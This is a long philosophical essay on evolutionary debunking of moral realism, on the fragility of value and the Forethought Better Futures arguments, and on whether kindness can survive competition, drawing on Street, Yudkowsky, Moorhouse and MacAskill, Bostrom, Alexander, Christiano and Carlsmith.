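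FitzPatrick is right that Street cannot simply assume that selection contaminated all moral reasoning. Students bought less meat after studying an argument against factory farming, which kinship and reciprocity don't predict. But the comparison with physics has limits, because a physicist can test her theory against instrument readings, while a moral philosopher has little to check a principle against except other moral judgements. Singer's "escalator of reason" could also move only people who already had some sympathy. The case against trafficking starts from the badness of suffering, and selection strongly influenced how we feel about suffering.

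### Third-factor replies

Other realists accept that selection shaped most of our values and try to explain why those values came out roughly true anyway. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch suggested that a third factor could explain why our values match moral truths even if neither causes the other. His explanation assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, and it would have done so whether or not survival was good. Since survival is good, on Enoch's assumption, their beliefs ended up near the truth.

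Erik Wielenberg's version concerns rights. Anyone who can wonder whether she has rights must have a fairly sophisticated mind. If having such a mind gives a creature rights, her belief that she has them will be true.

Enoch's critics object that he assumes survival is good, which selection would have led him to believe whether or not it was true. One of Yudkowsky's baby-eating aliens could argue in the same way that, because eating children is good and selection led its ancestors to value it, its species must have reached the truth. FitzPatrick adds that, even on Enoch's account, the agreement between our beliefs and the truth ultimately rests on an accident.

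Katia Vavova replies to this complaint that if we may assume nothing about what is good, we also have no grounds for saying that selection led us astray. We can't know that a boat has missed Bermuda without knowing something about where Bermuda is. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether or not it is true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, creatures that evolved to seek pleasure and avoid pain will have many true beliefs about value. If it is false, we are badly mistaken about value, and realists should accept that.

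Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without using it, so it would be unreasonable to demand that realists defend their moral beliefs without using any. But the explanation of how eyesight evolved includes things that eyes detect, such as the lions that ate animals with poor sight, whereas Enoch's explanation of why we value survival would be the same if survival had no value. Realists usually reply that basic moral truths, like those of arithmetic, could not have been otherwise. But someone who believes a theorem because a coin landed heads doesn't know that it is true, even though it could not have been false. Third-factor replies such as Enoch's show that realists can hold a consistent set of beliefs, but consistency is not enough to show that they have moral knowledge.

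### Whether impartial kindness is safer than love

Henry Sidgwick, who had objected to Darwin's remarks about bees, ended *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) with a problem he couldn't solve. Pursuing one's own good and pursuing everyone's good impartially seemed equally rational to him, but the two sometimes conflict. He called this the dualism of practical reason.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that the way to defend objective ethics against Street also resolves Sidgwick's problem in favour of impartiality. They trust an intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers reach it independently, and neither selection nor any other process unconnected with truth plausibly explains it. Selection can explain why people put themselves and their families first, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer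 doubt that it can explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. They attribute this belief to reason, which helped our ancestors in many ways and may have brought this insight with it.

If they are right, kindness to strangers has better support than parental love. They allow that parents may have special duties to their own children, but they want a justification other than how strongly parents feel. One possible justification is that children do better when someone is devoted to them.

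Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, found a serious gap in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument that evolution discredits partiality. The principle of impartial benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but doesn't specify what that good consists of. Freedom from pain is an obvious candidate, but few values have a plainer evolutionary explanation. As Street remarks, an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits our beliefs that suffering is bad and that love and friendship are valuable. We would then know that everyone's good matters equally but have no idea what that good is. If realists can defend the belief that suffering is bad despite its evolutionary explanation, de Lazari-Radek and Singer can no longer use evolution to dismiss partiality.

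De Lazari-Radek and Singer foresaw part of this problem. They replied that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, no theory gains an advantage and we can go back to comparing their other merits. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about what makes him great.

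Selection also probably would not make egoism in Sidgwick's sense attractive, because it favours concern for relatives and allies as well as oneself, while his egoist gives no weight to anyone else's good. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that rational benevolence is also open to debunking.

Crisp (2025) makes the same point about egoism in a reassessment that reuses the earlier paper's title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He adds that arithmetic's usefulness to our ancestors is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. He also doubts de Lazari-Radek and Singer's suggestion that the world's moral traditions agree on impartial benevolence, because many teach kindness within particular roles and relationships.

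Even so, Crisp has moved closer to their conclusion. He once defended Sidgwick's dualism, but he now doubts that self-interest is as rational as benevolence. He imagines one planet where rational beings throw away well-being for no reason, and another where they willingly give up their own good for others and don't care whose good it is. The wasteful beings seem less rational to him than the unselfish ones. Egoism also requires a self that lasts through time, and he has come to take seriously the Buddhist view that there are only moments of consciousness. These reasons are philosophical, and their strength doesn't depend on how humans evolved. Crisp holds his conclusions tentatively, because he thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they disagree with others who are equally able.

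Joshua Greene's work on trolley problems shows that we cannot sort good intuitions from bad by their origins alone. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but not to push a man off a bridge to stop it. Greene suggests that pushing triggers an old aversion to violence at close quarters, which we should not mistake for a moral reason. In experiments he and colleagues published in 2009, 31% of people approved of pushing the man, while 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. Only 33% approved of pushing him with a pole, which involves no touching. Much of the response therefore seems to depend on whether the killer uses his own muscular force. But to conclude that we should disregard this response, we must also judge that such force makes no moral difference, and we cannot learn that from biology.

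### Whether the argument discredits too much

Kahane's point about pain is part of a wider worry. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common objection that selection also shaped our judgements about reasons for belief, such as the judgement that a witness who saw an accident deserves more trust than someone who heard about it. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, the objection goes, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief. Whether fossils support the theory of evolution would then depend on our attitudes, which sounds absurd.

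Street accepts in a note that her argument probably extends to reasons for belief. This is uncomfortable, because someone with strange enough attitudes to evidence would then have no reason to accept her premises. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, following Sidgwick, similarly object that anyone who makes a debunking argument must eventually rely on some principle that just seems true.

A defender of Street could answer that following the evidence helped our ancestors because it usually led them to the truth about lions and water, whereas her account explains our values without assuming that any of them are true. This reply helps justify our beliefs about lions, but it doesn't obviously justify the further claim that we *ought* to believe what the evidence supports. The objection to Street is a good reason not to discard a belief merely because selection helps to explain it, but realists still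 have to explain how anyone came to know moral truths.

### Value that depends on valuers

Realists think some things were valuable before anyone valued them, but Street thinks nothing was valuable until there were creatures that valued things. Those that valued certain things tended to survive. Her example of this view is constructivism, which holds that a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their values against one another and the facts. If so, it is no coincidence that evolution led us to value things that really are valuable, because our values determine what is valuable.

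This still leaves room for mistakes. A man may think that outsiders deserve worse treatment and also that nobody should suffer because of where they were born. If he would give up the first belief after comparing the two, he is already wrong by his own standards.

Pain seems to be a counterexample, because agony looks bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks us to imagine a patient who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. He has reason to let the leg heal so that he can walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. And if pain is by definition a sensation that one is inclined to stop, its badness depends on that inclination. Realists can agree with much of this and still say that a baby's earache is bad because of how it feels to her, and would be bad even if every adult judged otherwise.

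Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he doesn't mind what he will suffer on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this clearly irrational. Street later defended the man, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, explains one way she reads the case, in which his preferences change at midnight. He then wakes on Tuesday bitterly regretting the operation he scheduled, and his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict. A man who didn't mind the pain even on the Tuesday would be very odd, but it is harder to say what mistake he would be making.

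Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. On Street's view, he has no reason to stop if none of his other values conflict with this one. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard disagree, because they think anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity in other people too. Walden describes this as a dispute over what in a person makes her judgements correct. Kantians think it is a faculty of practical reason that all agents share, while Street thinks it is the attitudes the person happens to have. A successful Kantian argument would show that every rational being has reason to be kind, whatever it happens to value, but no such argument has won general agreement.

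Yudkowsky's aliens are in the same position as Caligula. If their belief in eating children survived all their reflection, Street would have to say that they were not mistaken, but not that humans should leave them alone. Whether to rescue the children depends on what humans have reason to do, and humans would decide that by their own values, including pity for the children.

### Yudkowsky's dialogue on the origin of love

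In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky imagines two people discussing how a universe without love could produce it. One keeps marvelling, while the other keeps replying that there is no mystery and explains parental love, adoption and true friendship with the familiar theories of kinship, evolved adaptations and alliances. Asked about Gandhi, the second speaker says that humans evolved to argue about what people should do, and that these arguments, combined with empathy and a preference for simple principles, can lead someone to conclude that they should not hurt anybody.

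The first speaker suspects that this could explain any behaviour, which is a fair complaint about the part on Gandhi, but the main argument doesn't depend on that part. Human beings marvel that evolution produced love because they value love, and evolution gave them that value. Creatures with other values would be just as impressed by their own origins. Love also had to begin with something that was not love, or it could never have begun. The speakers end up calling its arrival a moral miracle, meaning that it is unsurprising as a physical event and astonishing only when judged by the values it produced.

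This is a good answer to the question of how a loveless process could create a loving animal. A cause need not resemble its effect, and realists can accept that as easily as Street can. The dialogue is less helpful in explaining why evolution produced love here instead of the aliens' values, because we can know exactly how an event came about without knowing how likely it was.

A third person may find it remarkable that evolution produced something that really is good. If a man looks up the winning lottery number, calls it his favourite and is amazed that it won, there is nothing to explain. But if he had sealed the number in an envelope before the draw, we would want to know how he did it. Yudkowsky's second speaker thinks we are like the man who chose his favourite after the draw, because our standard of goodness came from evolution. Moral realists think that standard was fixed independently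 of what evolution produced, like the number in the envelope. The speaker's charge that the question is circular therefore works only if moral realism is false.

Yudkowsky gives two arguments for antirealism. The first is that no argument for the importance of love would persuade "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values of its own. This is weak, because a mind with no rules of inference wouldn't accept a proof in arithmetic either. The second is that it would be too much of a coincidence if some standard outside humanity favoured the same things that humans evolved to love. This is essentially Street's argument, and realists can make the same replies to it. Yudkowsky needs antirealism to remove the realist's puzzle, but his case for it is no stronger than Street's.

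Elsewhere Yudkowsky resists the idea that love is good merely because people value it. He treats "good" as a name for what humans actually care about, so if everyone took a pill that made them love murder, murder would still be wrong. In her 2006 paper, Street counts views of this kind as antirealist because other creatures could fix the meaning of their own word "good" in the same way. They and humans would then be talking about different things, and neither would be mistaken.

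### Verdicts on love and kindness

The mother who has read the evolutionary account of her love would get different answers from these views:

| View | Does her child matter? | Does a stranger's suffering matter? | Are the child-eating aliens mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, if reasoning or a third factor connects our values with the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realism, if nothing connects them | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
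| Joyce's scepticism | She can love the child but should suspend judgement about duty | She can care but should suspend judgement about duty | We should suspend judgement |
| Street's constructivism | Yes, if her values support this on reflection | Yes, for anyone whose values support this on reflection | Not if their values are consistent |
| Kantian constructivism | Yes | Yes, for every rational agent | Yes, if they are rational agents |

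On every view in the table on which her child matters, the mother has a reason to care for it. Realists may find it harder to show that she should care for it more than for the child next door. If a child matters because it can suffer and flourish, both children matter equally, and she needs some other reason to favor her own, such as her relationship with it or its need for a devoted parent. This is easier to show on Street's view, because the mother's special attachment is one of the values that give her reasons.

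Hostility to outsiders is often mistaken whether or not there are any moral truths. For example, a voter who wants to keep refugees out because he thinks they carry disease is wrong if they don't. Realists and Kantians can also call a well-informed and perfectly consistent bigot mistaken, but Street cannot. Even on her view, though, people who despise outsiders are often wrong, because many of them hold false beliefs about outsiders or value fairness enough to change their minds.

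Learning why mothers evolved to love their children does not show a mother that she was wrong about her child. Kindness more often needs correcting, because people overlook some of those it could include. Someone who hates cruelty may buy eggs from a closed shed without knowing how the hens live. If she would object once she knew, her own values already give her a reason to buy different eggs.

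## Whether evolved values aim at good futures

People who say that evolved values could ground a good future may mean that these values set the standard for a good future. They may also mean that the values would motivate people to bring that future about, or that people share them closely enough to agree on what to do. These are different claims. For example, a shopper may have a reason to buy different eggs, but it does the hens no good unless she acts on it, and little good unless many other shoppers do the same.

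Values can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. Villagers might all think it would be wonderful to leave their great-grandchildren a forest, yet never plant a tree because the work is hard and they won't live to enjoy the result. Or they might be eager to plant but delay for thirty years because they can't agree on whether to plant oaks or pines.

### One criterion, many values

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines people who care only about reproducing. They would presumably fill the galaxies with the most efficient replicators possible. Most people find this prospect dull, which he attributes to their tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge. He knows these tastes also came from natural selection, but he doesn't see that as a reason to give them up. On his view, human values can supply a standard for the future that has little to do with reproductive success.

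He drew a more alarming conclusion in *Value is Fragile* (2009), claiming that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals. He imagined minds with all but one human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. One that didn't care whether its feelings were about anything real might enjoy the sense of having helped a friend without ever helping anyone. One that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

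*Complexity of value*, a short reference entry on the Alignment Forum, separates two claims about values. Values are complex if a few simple rules can't sum them up, and fragile if losing a small part of them leads to results most people would find unacceptable. A phone number is similarly fragile, because with one wrong digit you don't reach your friend at all. But complex things need not be fragile, as a stew with thirty ingredients will usually still turn out fine without the bay leaf.

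Whether values are fragile depends partly on how they combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the Better Futures series from the research organisation Forethought, suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each with a score between 0 and 1:

| Future | Scores | Average | Product |
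|---|---|---|---|
| Good in every way | 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Good in every way but one | 0.9 on four, 0.05 on one | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Middling in every way | 0.5 on all five | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The second future is still a good one if values add up, but if they multiply, its single flaw makes it no better than the third. When the five scores are random and independent, their expected product is about 0.03, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as the best one in a thousand. A real society's scores would probably not be independent, though, since people who protect freedom may also be more likely to notice suffering.

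Some of Yudkowsky's critics argued that boredom, at least, would survive, because any intelligent agent has to try new things to learn. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only as much as it needs. A gambler with ten slot machines might try them all for an hour and then play the best one forever. In a changing world, the gambler would have reasons to keep exploring, but exploring because it is useful is different from enjoying novelty for its own sake.

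The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, makes a better objection. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole value, which is like leaving out the nose, but a more likely mistake would be to get several values slightly wrong. In the table, lowering one score from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the product only from 0.59 to 0.52.

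The usual reply is that small differences between goals grow when someone powerful pursues a goal to its extreme. A father who wants his daughter to be happy and one who wants her to smile would both buy her a bicycle. If they could rearrange her nerves and muscles, the second father could make her smile without the bicycle. Two goals can therefore lead to the same actions in ordinary life and to different ones when people have more power, but Carlsmith points out that we would need to know much more about when and why this happens.

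Yudkowsky does not always require a good future to inherit human values in detail. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he writes that if aliens had independently evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness, humans might want to be friends with them. People would also gladly lose some of the traits they inherited. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?* gives the example of needing someone to fear and hate in order to feel motivated.

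Yudkowsky seems right about consciousness, since it is hard to see what would be good about a universe in which nobody felt anything. But he seems to overstate the importance of boredom. Endless repetition of one wonderful afternoon would be a terrible waste, but many people would still prefer it to an empty universe.

### Concern that does not grow with numbers

Even people with a good standard may not be moved by it when the numbers are large. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to two American shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that were killing migrating birds. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, and others read 20,000 or 200,000. On average, the three groups offered $80, $78 and $88, which works out to four cents a bird for the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent for the last.

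Psychologists call this scope neglect. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that their feelings about that picture determine how much they offer. If so, the number of birds makes little difference because the picture stays the same. This fits the earlier evidence that human concern responds to cues.

The bird study has serious weaknesses. Exxon paid for it while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. The questionnaire described the birds as a share of the population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so all three numbers may have seemed negligible. In another version, people accepted or rejected a fixed price. The share who accepted was about 30% at both $250 and $1,000, and leaving out the $1,000 offers cut the estimated average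 by more than half. The answers probably reflect people's general attitude to birds more than what they would really pay.

The economist Richard Carson answered in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that researchers had run more than 30 similar tests with separate groups of people, and that most of these tests found people would pay more to protect more. Economists still argue about these methods. Whitehead (2024), for example, replies to Desvousges and two colleagues about a later survey.

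Total indifference to numbers therefore seems to be the exception. But a survey passes this kind of test if people reliably offer more for the larger good, even if they offer $80 to save some birds and only $120 to save a hundred times as many. We shouldn't expect offers to rise in proportion, since few people who would give $80 could give $8,000. Willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much people think the birds matter, but it is closer to what determines how many they save.

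Factory farming is a harder case because people actually make these choices. They slaughter about 73 billion chickens a year, many after short lives in crowded sheds. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. That depends on how much a chicken suffers and how we should weigh its suffering against benefits to people, both of which are very uncertain. But there are so many chickens that their total suffering could matter a great deal even if each one's counts for very little.

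Most people already think it wrong to make an animal suffer for a trivial reason, but they mainly lack the motivation to act on this belief. Buyers see the cheap meat but not the suffering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, adds that much past moral progress happened because people who were wronged argued, marched and went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed to suffer or serve without complaint.

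### Whether reflection would help

Reflection can correct scope neglect in someone who already cares about each bird. Once she notices that 198,000 more birds would die under one plan than another, she has a reason to prefer the better plan without needing new values. But people don't always draw that conclusion, even when they can compare the options directly. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) describes a survey of what Americans would pay to protect endangered species. Separate groups offered significantly more for a larger set of species than for a smaller one, but people who valued both sets did not. The researchers found this surprising, and it may be a quirk of their survey.

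Acting on a conclusion is harder than reaching it. The students who studied an argument against factory farming cut back on meat only slightly. Buchanan and Powell expect concern to widen in safe societies, but even these societies have kept their factory farms.

Forethought imagines a man buying his partner a birthday present. He may suspect that after countless years of reflection he could no longer justify spending the money on her instead of a stranger, but he will probably still buy it. Likewise, politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. People with brilliant AI advisers might do the same, and never ask whether their aims were mistaken.

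Billionaires' giving so far is a discouraging sign of what people would do with greater wealth. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Greater wealth might still help if people run out of things to want for themselves and give the rest away. But people could also find selfish uses for almost unlimited wealth, such as making a thousand blissful copies of themselves or owning more galaxies than a rival.

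### How fragility would divide people

The argument that small differences in values ruin a future applies to humans as well as to aliens and machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of one perfect experience repeated forever, or with a life of pleasant illusions. If they still thought so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard a future shaped by their preferences as almost worthless.

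People who seem to agree could also come to disagree sharply. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would support the same hospitals today. If they could turn whole galaxies into happy minds, they would have to decide exactly which state of mind was best. If their answers differed slightly, each might think the other was wasting nearly everything. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

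This conclusion assumes that people's values would remain different after reflection, and that the differences would matter a great deal when someone pursues those values with enormous power. Either assumption could be false. For example, the second classical utilitarian might decide that the first one's favourite state of mind is nearly as good as her own.

Anyone who accepts both assumptions without limit shouldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even himself a year from now, since he might read a book or fall in love and come to want something slightly different. Carlsmith calls this an even deeper atheism and doesn't endorse it. He thinks that a great many people, given complete power, would produce something much better than a universe of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless future. The conclusion is absurd, which is a good reason to doubt that every small difference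 in values is ruinous. Still, anyone who expects humans to rule the universe safely because they share an evolutionary history has to explain why that history makes their values similar enough.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single ruler. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because laws, rivals and the need for cooperation keep any of them from deciding everything. A reader of his essay added that if other people's different values were so harmful, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good point about a world where power is widely spread, but Carlsmith also warns that a balance of power isn't enough if nobody cares about anything good, and those who do care need enough strength to protect it.

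### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good a future with abundance, freedom and no obvious disaster would be. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can live almost as they like, with no war, little animal suffering and a restored natural world. They measure its value by comparing it with gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1. If a coin toss between those two would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, then the utopia is worth less than 0.5. They call a future worth at least 0.5 "mostly great".

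How value grows with size determines whether it is as mad as it seems to risk everyone's life on a coin toss when a world like that is on offer. If twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a civilisation confined to our solar system achieves almost none of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even filling the whole Milky Way with happy people would achieve only one part in 20 billion. Achieving the full value would also require putting the resources to the best possible use, since a slightly inferior kind of life might be worth far less.

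We could avoid this result by supposing that value has an upper limit and that common-sense utopia already gets more than halfway to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that bad things also count. Suppose we add up the good and the bad separately, with the same kind of limit on each. If one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on good, one equally miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with joy would then not be mostly great if it also contained one such miserable solar system.

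The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes a mostly great future much easier to reach, but it also has a strange result. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million equally bad galaxies of misery would be worth nothing, and adding one common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great.

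Their argument shows that it's hard to state a simple theory on which a very good future is easy to reach. It is less persuasive as a reason to think common-sense utopia would be a failure. If value grows in proportion to size, a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would take that as proof that something is wrong with the theory.

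Their reaction differs from scope neglect about the birds, though a defender might equate the two. The birds in the oil ponds exist and will die if nobody helps them, while the people of the other galaxies will never exist unless somebody creates them. Someone can care about every bird without thinking that she wrongs anybody by leaving a galaxy empty.

### Agreement and trade

People can hit a narrow target if enough of them aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but there are plenty of aeroplanes because engineers wanted to build them. Forethought therefore asks whether most people would come to the right view of what makes a future good and act on it. The fact that people of very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom doesn't show that they would, because these are useful for almost any purpose. People with different aims may want similar things now but very different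 things as they pursue those aims further.

Some of today's moral agreement is also due to pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A similar need to get along may explain other cases in which moral views have converged, and that need might not last.

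If moral realism is true, people may find the best future too strange to want, and if it is false, nothing outside human beings would lead them to agree on what is best. Forethought thinks shared human nature is too weak to produce that agreement. Evolution made nearly everyone like pleasure and care about family, but there was no selection for a shared view of which experience is best among countless possible ones, most of which no human has ever had. Forethought therefore thinks it more likely that either hardly anyone would agree or humans, aliens and AI systems all would than that only humans would. This seems right about the finest details, though people might not care about those details as much as the argument assumes.

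*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) contrasts the view that a great future must have recognisably human values with the view that it must be radically different, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. People on both sides want to avoid catastrophe, but they may want very different things afterwards.

Groups with conflicting values might still make a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature. If each side has an even chance of total victory, worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, each can expect 50 from fighting. Instead, they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend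 on. If each side values this result at 60, both do better.

In a far more generous trade, people content with common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as many happy lives as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. Trade works less well between people who want to use all the same resources in different ways. Two believers who want the universe to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The two utilitarians with rival ideas of perfect happiness have the same problem. The next section examines Paul Christiano's more hopeful argument that altruists may gain influence over time because they are willing to wait.

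Trade also works only if people with good values have something to trade. If a few people hold all the power, the best views may not be represented among them. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. He loses out if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she keeps her word. Bob's kindness makes him easier to blackmail. Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources used to carry out such threats could destroy most of the future's value on many moral views.

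MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the possibility of convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are judgements, and they rest heavily on the assumption that few possible futures are near-best. They could mean a small chance of a near-best future, or the near certainty of a future that falls far short of the best but which almost everyone alive today would be delighted to live in.

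## Whether kindness survives further competition

People with good values can make agreements and trade only while they have some influence, and they could lose it to people who care less about others. Cave fish have lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use energy and are useless in the dark. Kindness also uses time and resources. Natural selection favoured it among human ancestors under particular conditions, and if those conditions end, selection could remove it.

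Genes are only a small part of the worry, because they change slowly. Firms, states and customs also spread or disappear depending on how well they compete, and this selection might be much faster among future minds that run on computers.

### Bostrom and Alexander

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, people learn to run human minds as computer programs. An employer could then copy a good worker in minutes, so the number of workers would grow until wages barely covered the computing each one needed. A worker who spent a tenth of her time on friends and music would lose her job to a copy who only worked. Employers might then replace whole minds with separate modules for tasks such as planning and calculation, and perhaps nothing in the system would be conscious.

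Bostrom considered the reply that play, art and humour are useful because they show off abilities that are hard to fake. He answered that an auditor could certify those abilities using fewer resources. Robert Frank's theory that guilt and love make promises credible has a similar weakness, since an unbreakable contract would reassure a business partner as much as a capacity for guilt does. Bostrom argued that past progress doesn't guarantee that such traits will survive, and that in some circumstances only a worldwide authority could preserve them, though he didn't claim that their loss was inevitable.

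In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes competitions that offer a chance to get ahead by giving up something else of value: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out" (quoted on LessWrong). Once everyone has made the same sacrifice, nobody is ahead and all are worse off. He named this process after Moloch, an ancient god to whom people reportedly sacrificed their children.

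One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's profit by $1. A filter that removes the waste costs $300.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer gains $299 by switching off his filter whatever the others do, so the farmers can go from earning $700 each to earning nothing, even though none of them wants this.

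Alexander also asked why life isn't already as bad as this suggests. Part of his answer was that resources are sometimes plentiful, that bodies have limits (even a slaveholder has to let people eat and sleep), and that firms and politicians often have to please customers and voters. He expected technology to weaken these protections, which would leave coordination as the main defence.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are slightly less than completely selfish, say 95% selfish. Taken literally, that isn't enough to save the lake. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If he values a stranger's dollar at five cents, that harm counts as only about $50 to him. But slightly unselfish farmers could fund enforcement. If each gave $10 a month, they would have $10,000 a month to spend on inspectors who could fine polluters.

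### Races that everyone would like to stop

Carlsmith separates two problems in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* One is what he calls negative-sum dynamics, where competition leaves all the participants worse off than some alternative. Examples include the lake, an arms race, and a rush to settle space in which everyone burns most of the available resources to travel faster. The economist Robin Hanson analysed this last possibility in the 1990s.

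The remedy is for competitors to agree on limits, which all of them have a reason to want. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, which saved all of them money. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew. Such agreements need a way to detect and punish violations, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will provide one.

Such agreements protect the people who make them. If the fish farmers agree to use filters, their profits rise, but the fish get only cleaner water and are still eaten. Ending the competition leaves people with more resources for kindness but does not make them kinder.

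### The strategy-stealing assumption

Agreement doesn't help if good values are a handicap, but they need not be. Suppose one billionaire wants to build hospitals and another wants to build statues of himself. Until they spend the money, both do best by investing well, hiring good lawyers and guarding their property. The philanthropist can copy anything that works for the other man and then build hospitals with the proceeds.

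In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. If it is true, people who start with 99% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-term future. They needn't be strong themselves. Carlsmith notes that parents can hire a security guard to protect their children.

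Carlsmith's main counterexample is a competitor he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts that reach a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people couldn't copy them without destroying the resources she needed. She also couldn't get them to agree that both sides should slow down, because the locusts like things as they are. Even a competitor who wanted to build statues would accept that deal, since he would need material to build them from.

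A small handicap matters a great deal if it compounds. Suppose locusts start with 1% of all resources and their holdings grow by 1% more than everyone else's at each step. The ratio of their resources to everyone else's after *t* steps is

(1/99) × 1.01^*t*.

The two sides are equal when 1.01^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99/ln 1.01, or about 460 steps.

| Steps | Locusts' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
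| 231 | 9% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 924 | 99% |

If each step takes a year, locusts need more than four centuries to catch up, but minds that copied themselves every day could do it in about 15 months. A one-time handicap hardly matters, since a single gain of 1% would raise the locusts' share only from 1% to 1.01%. If competition ends after 100 steps because all the resources have secure owners, locusts end up with less than 3%.

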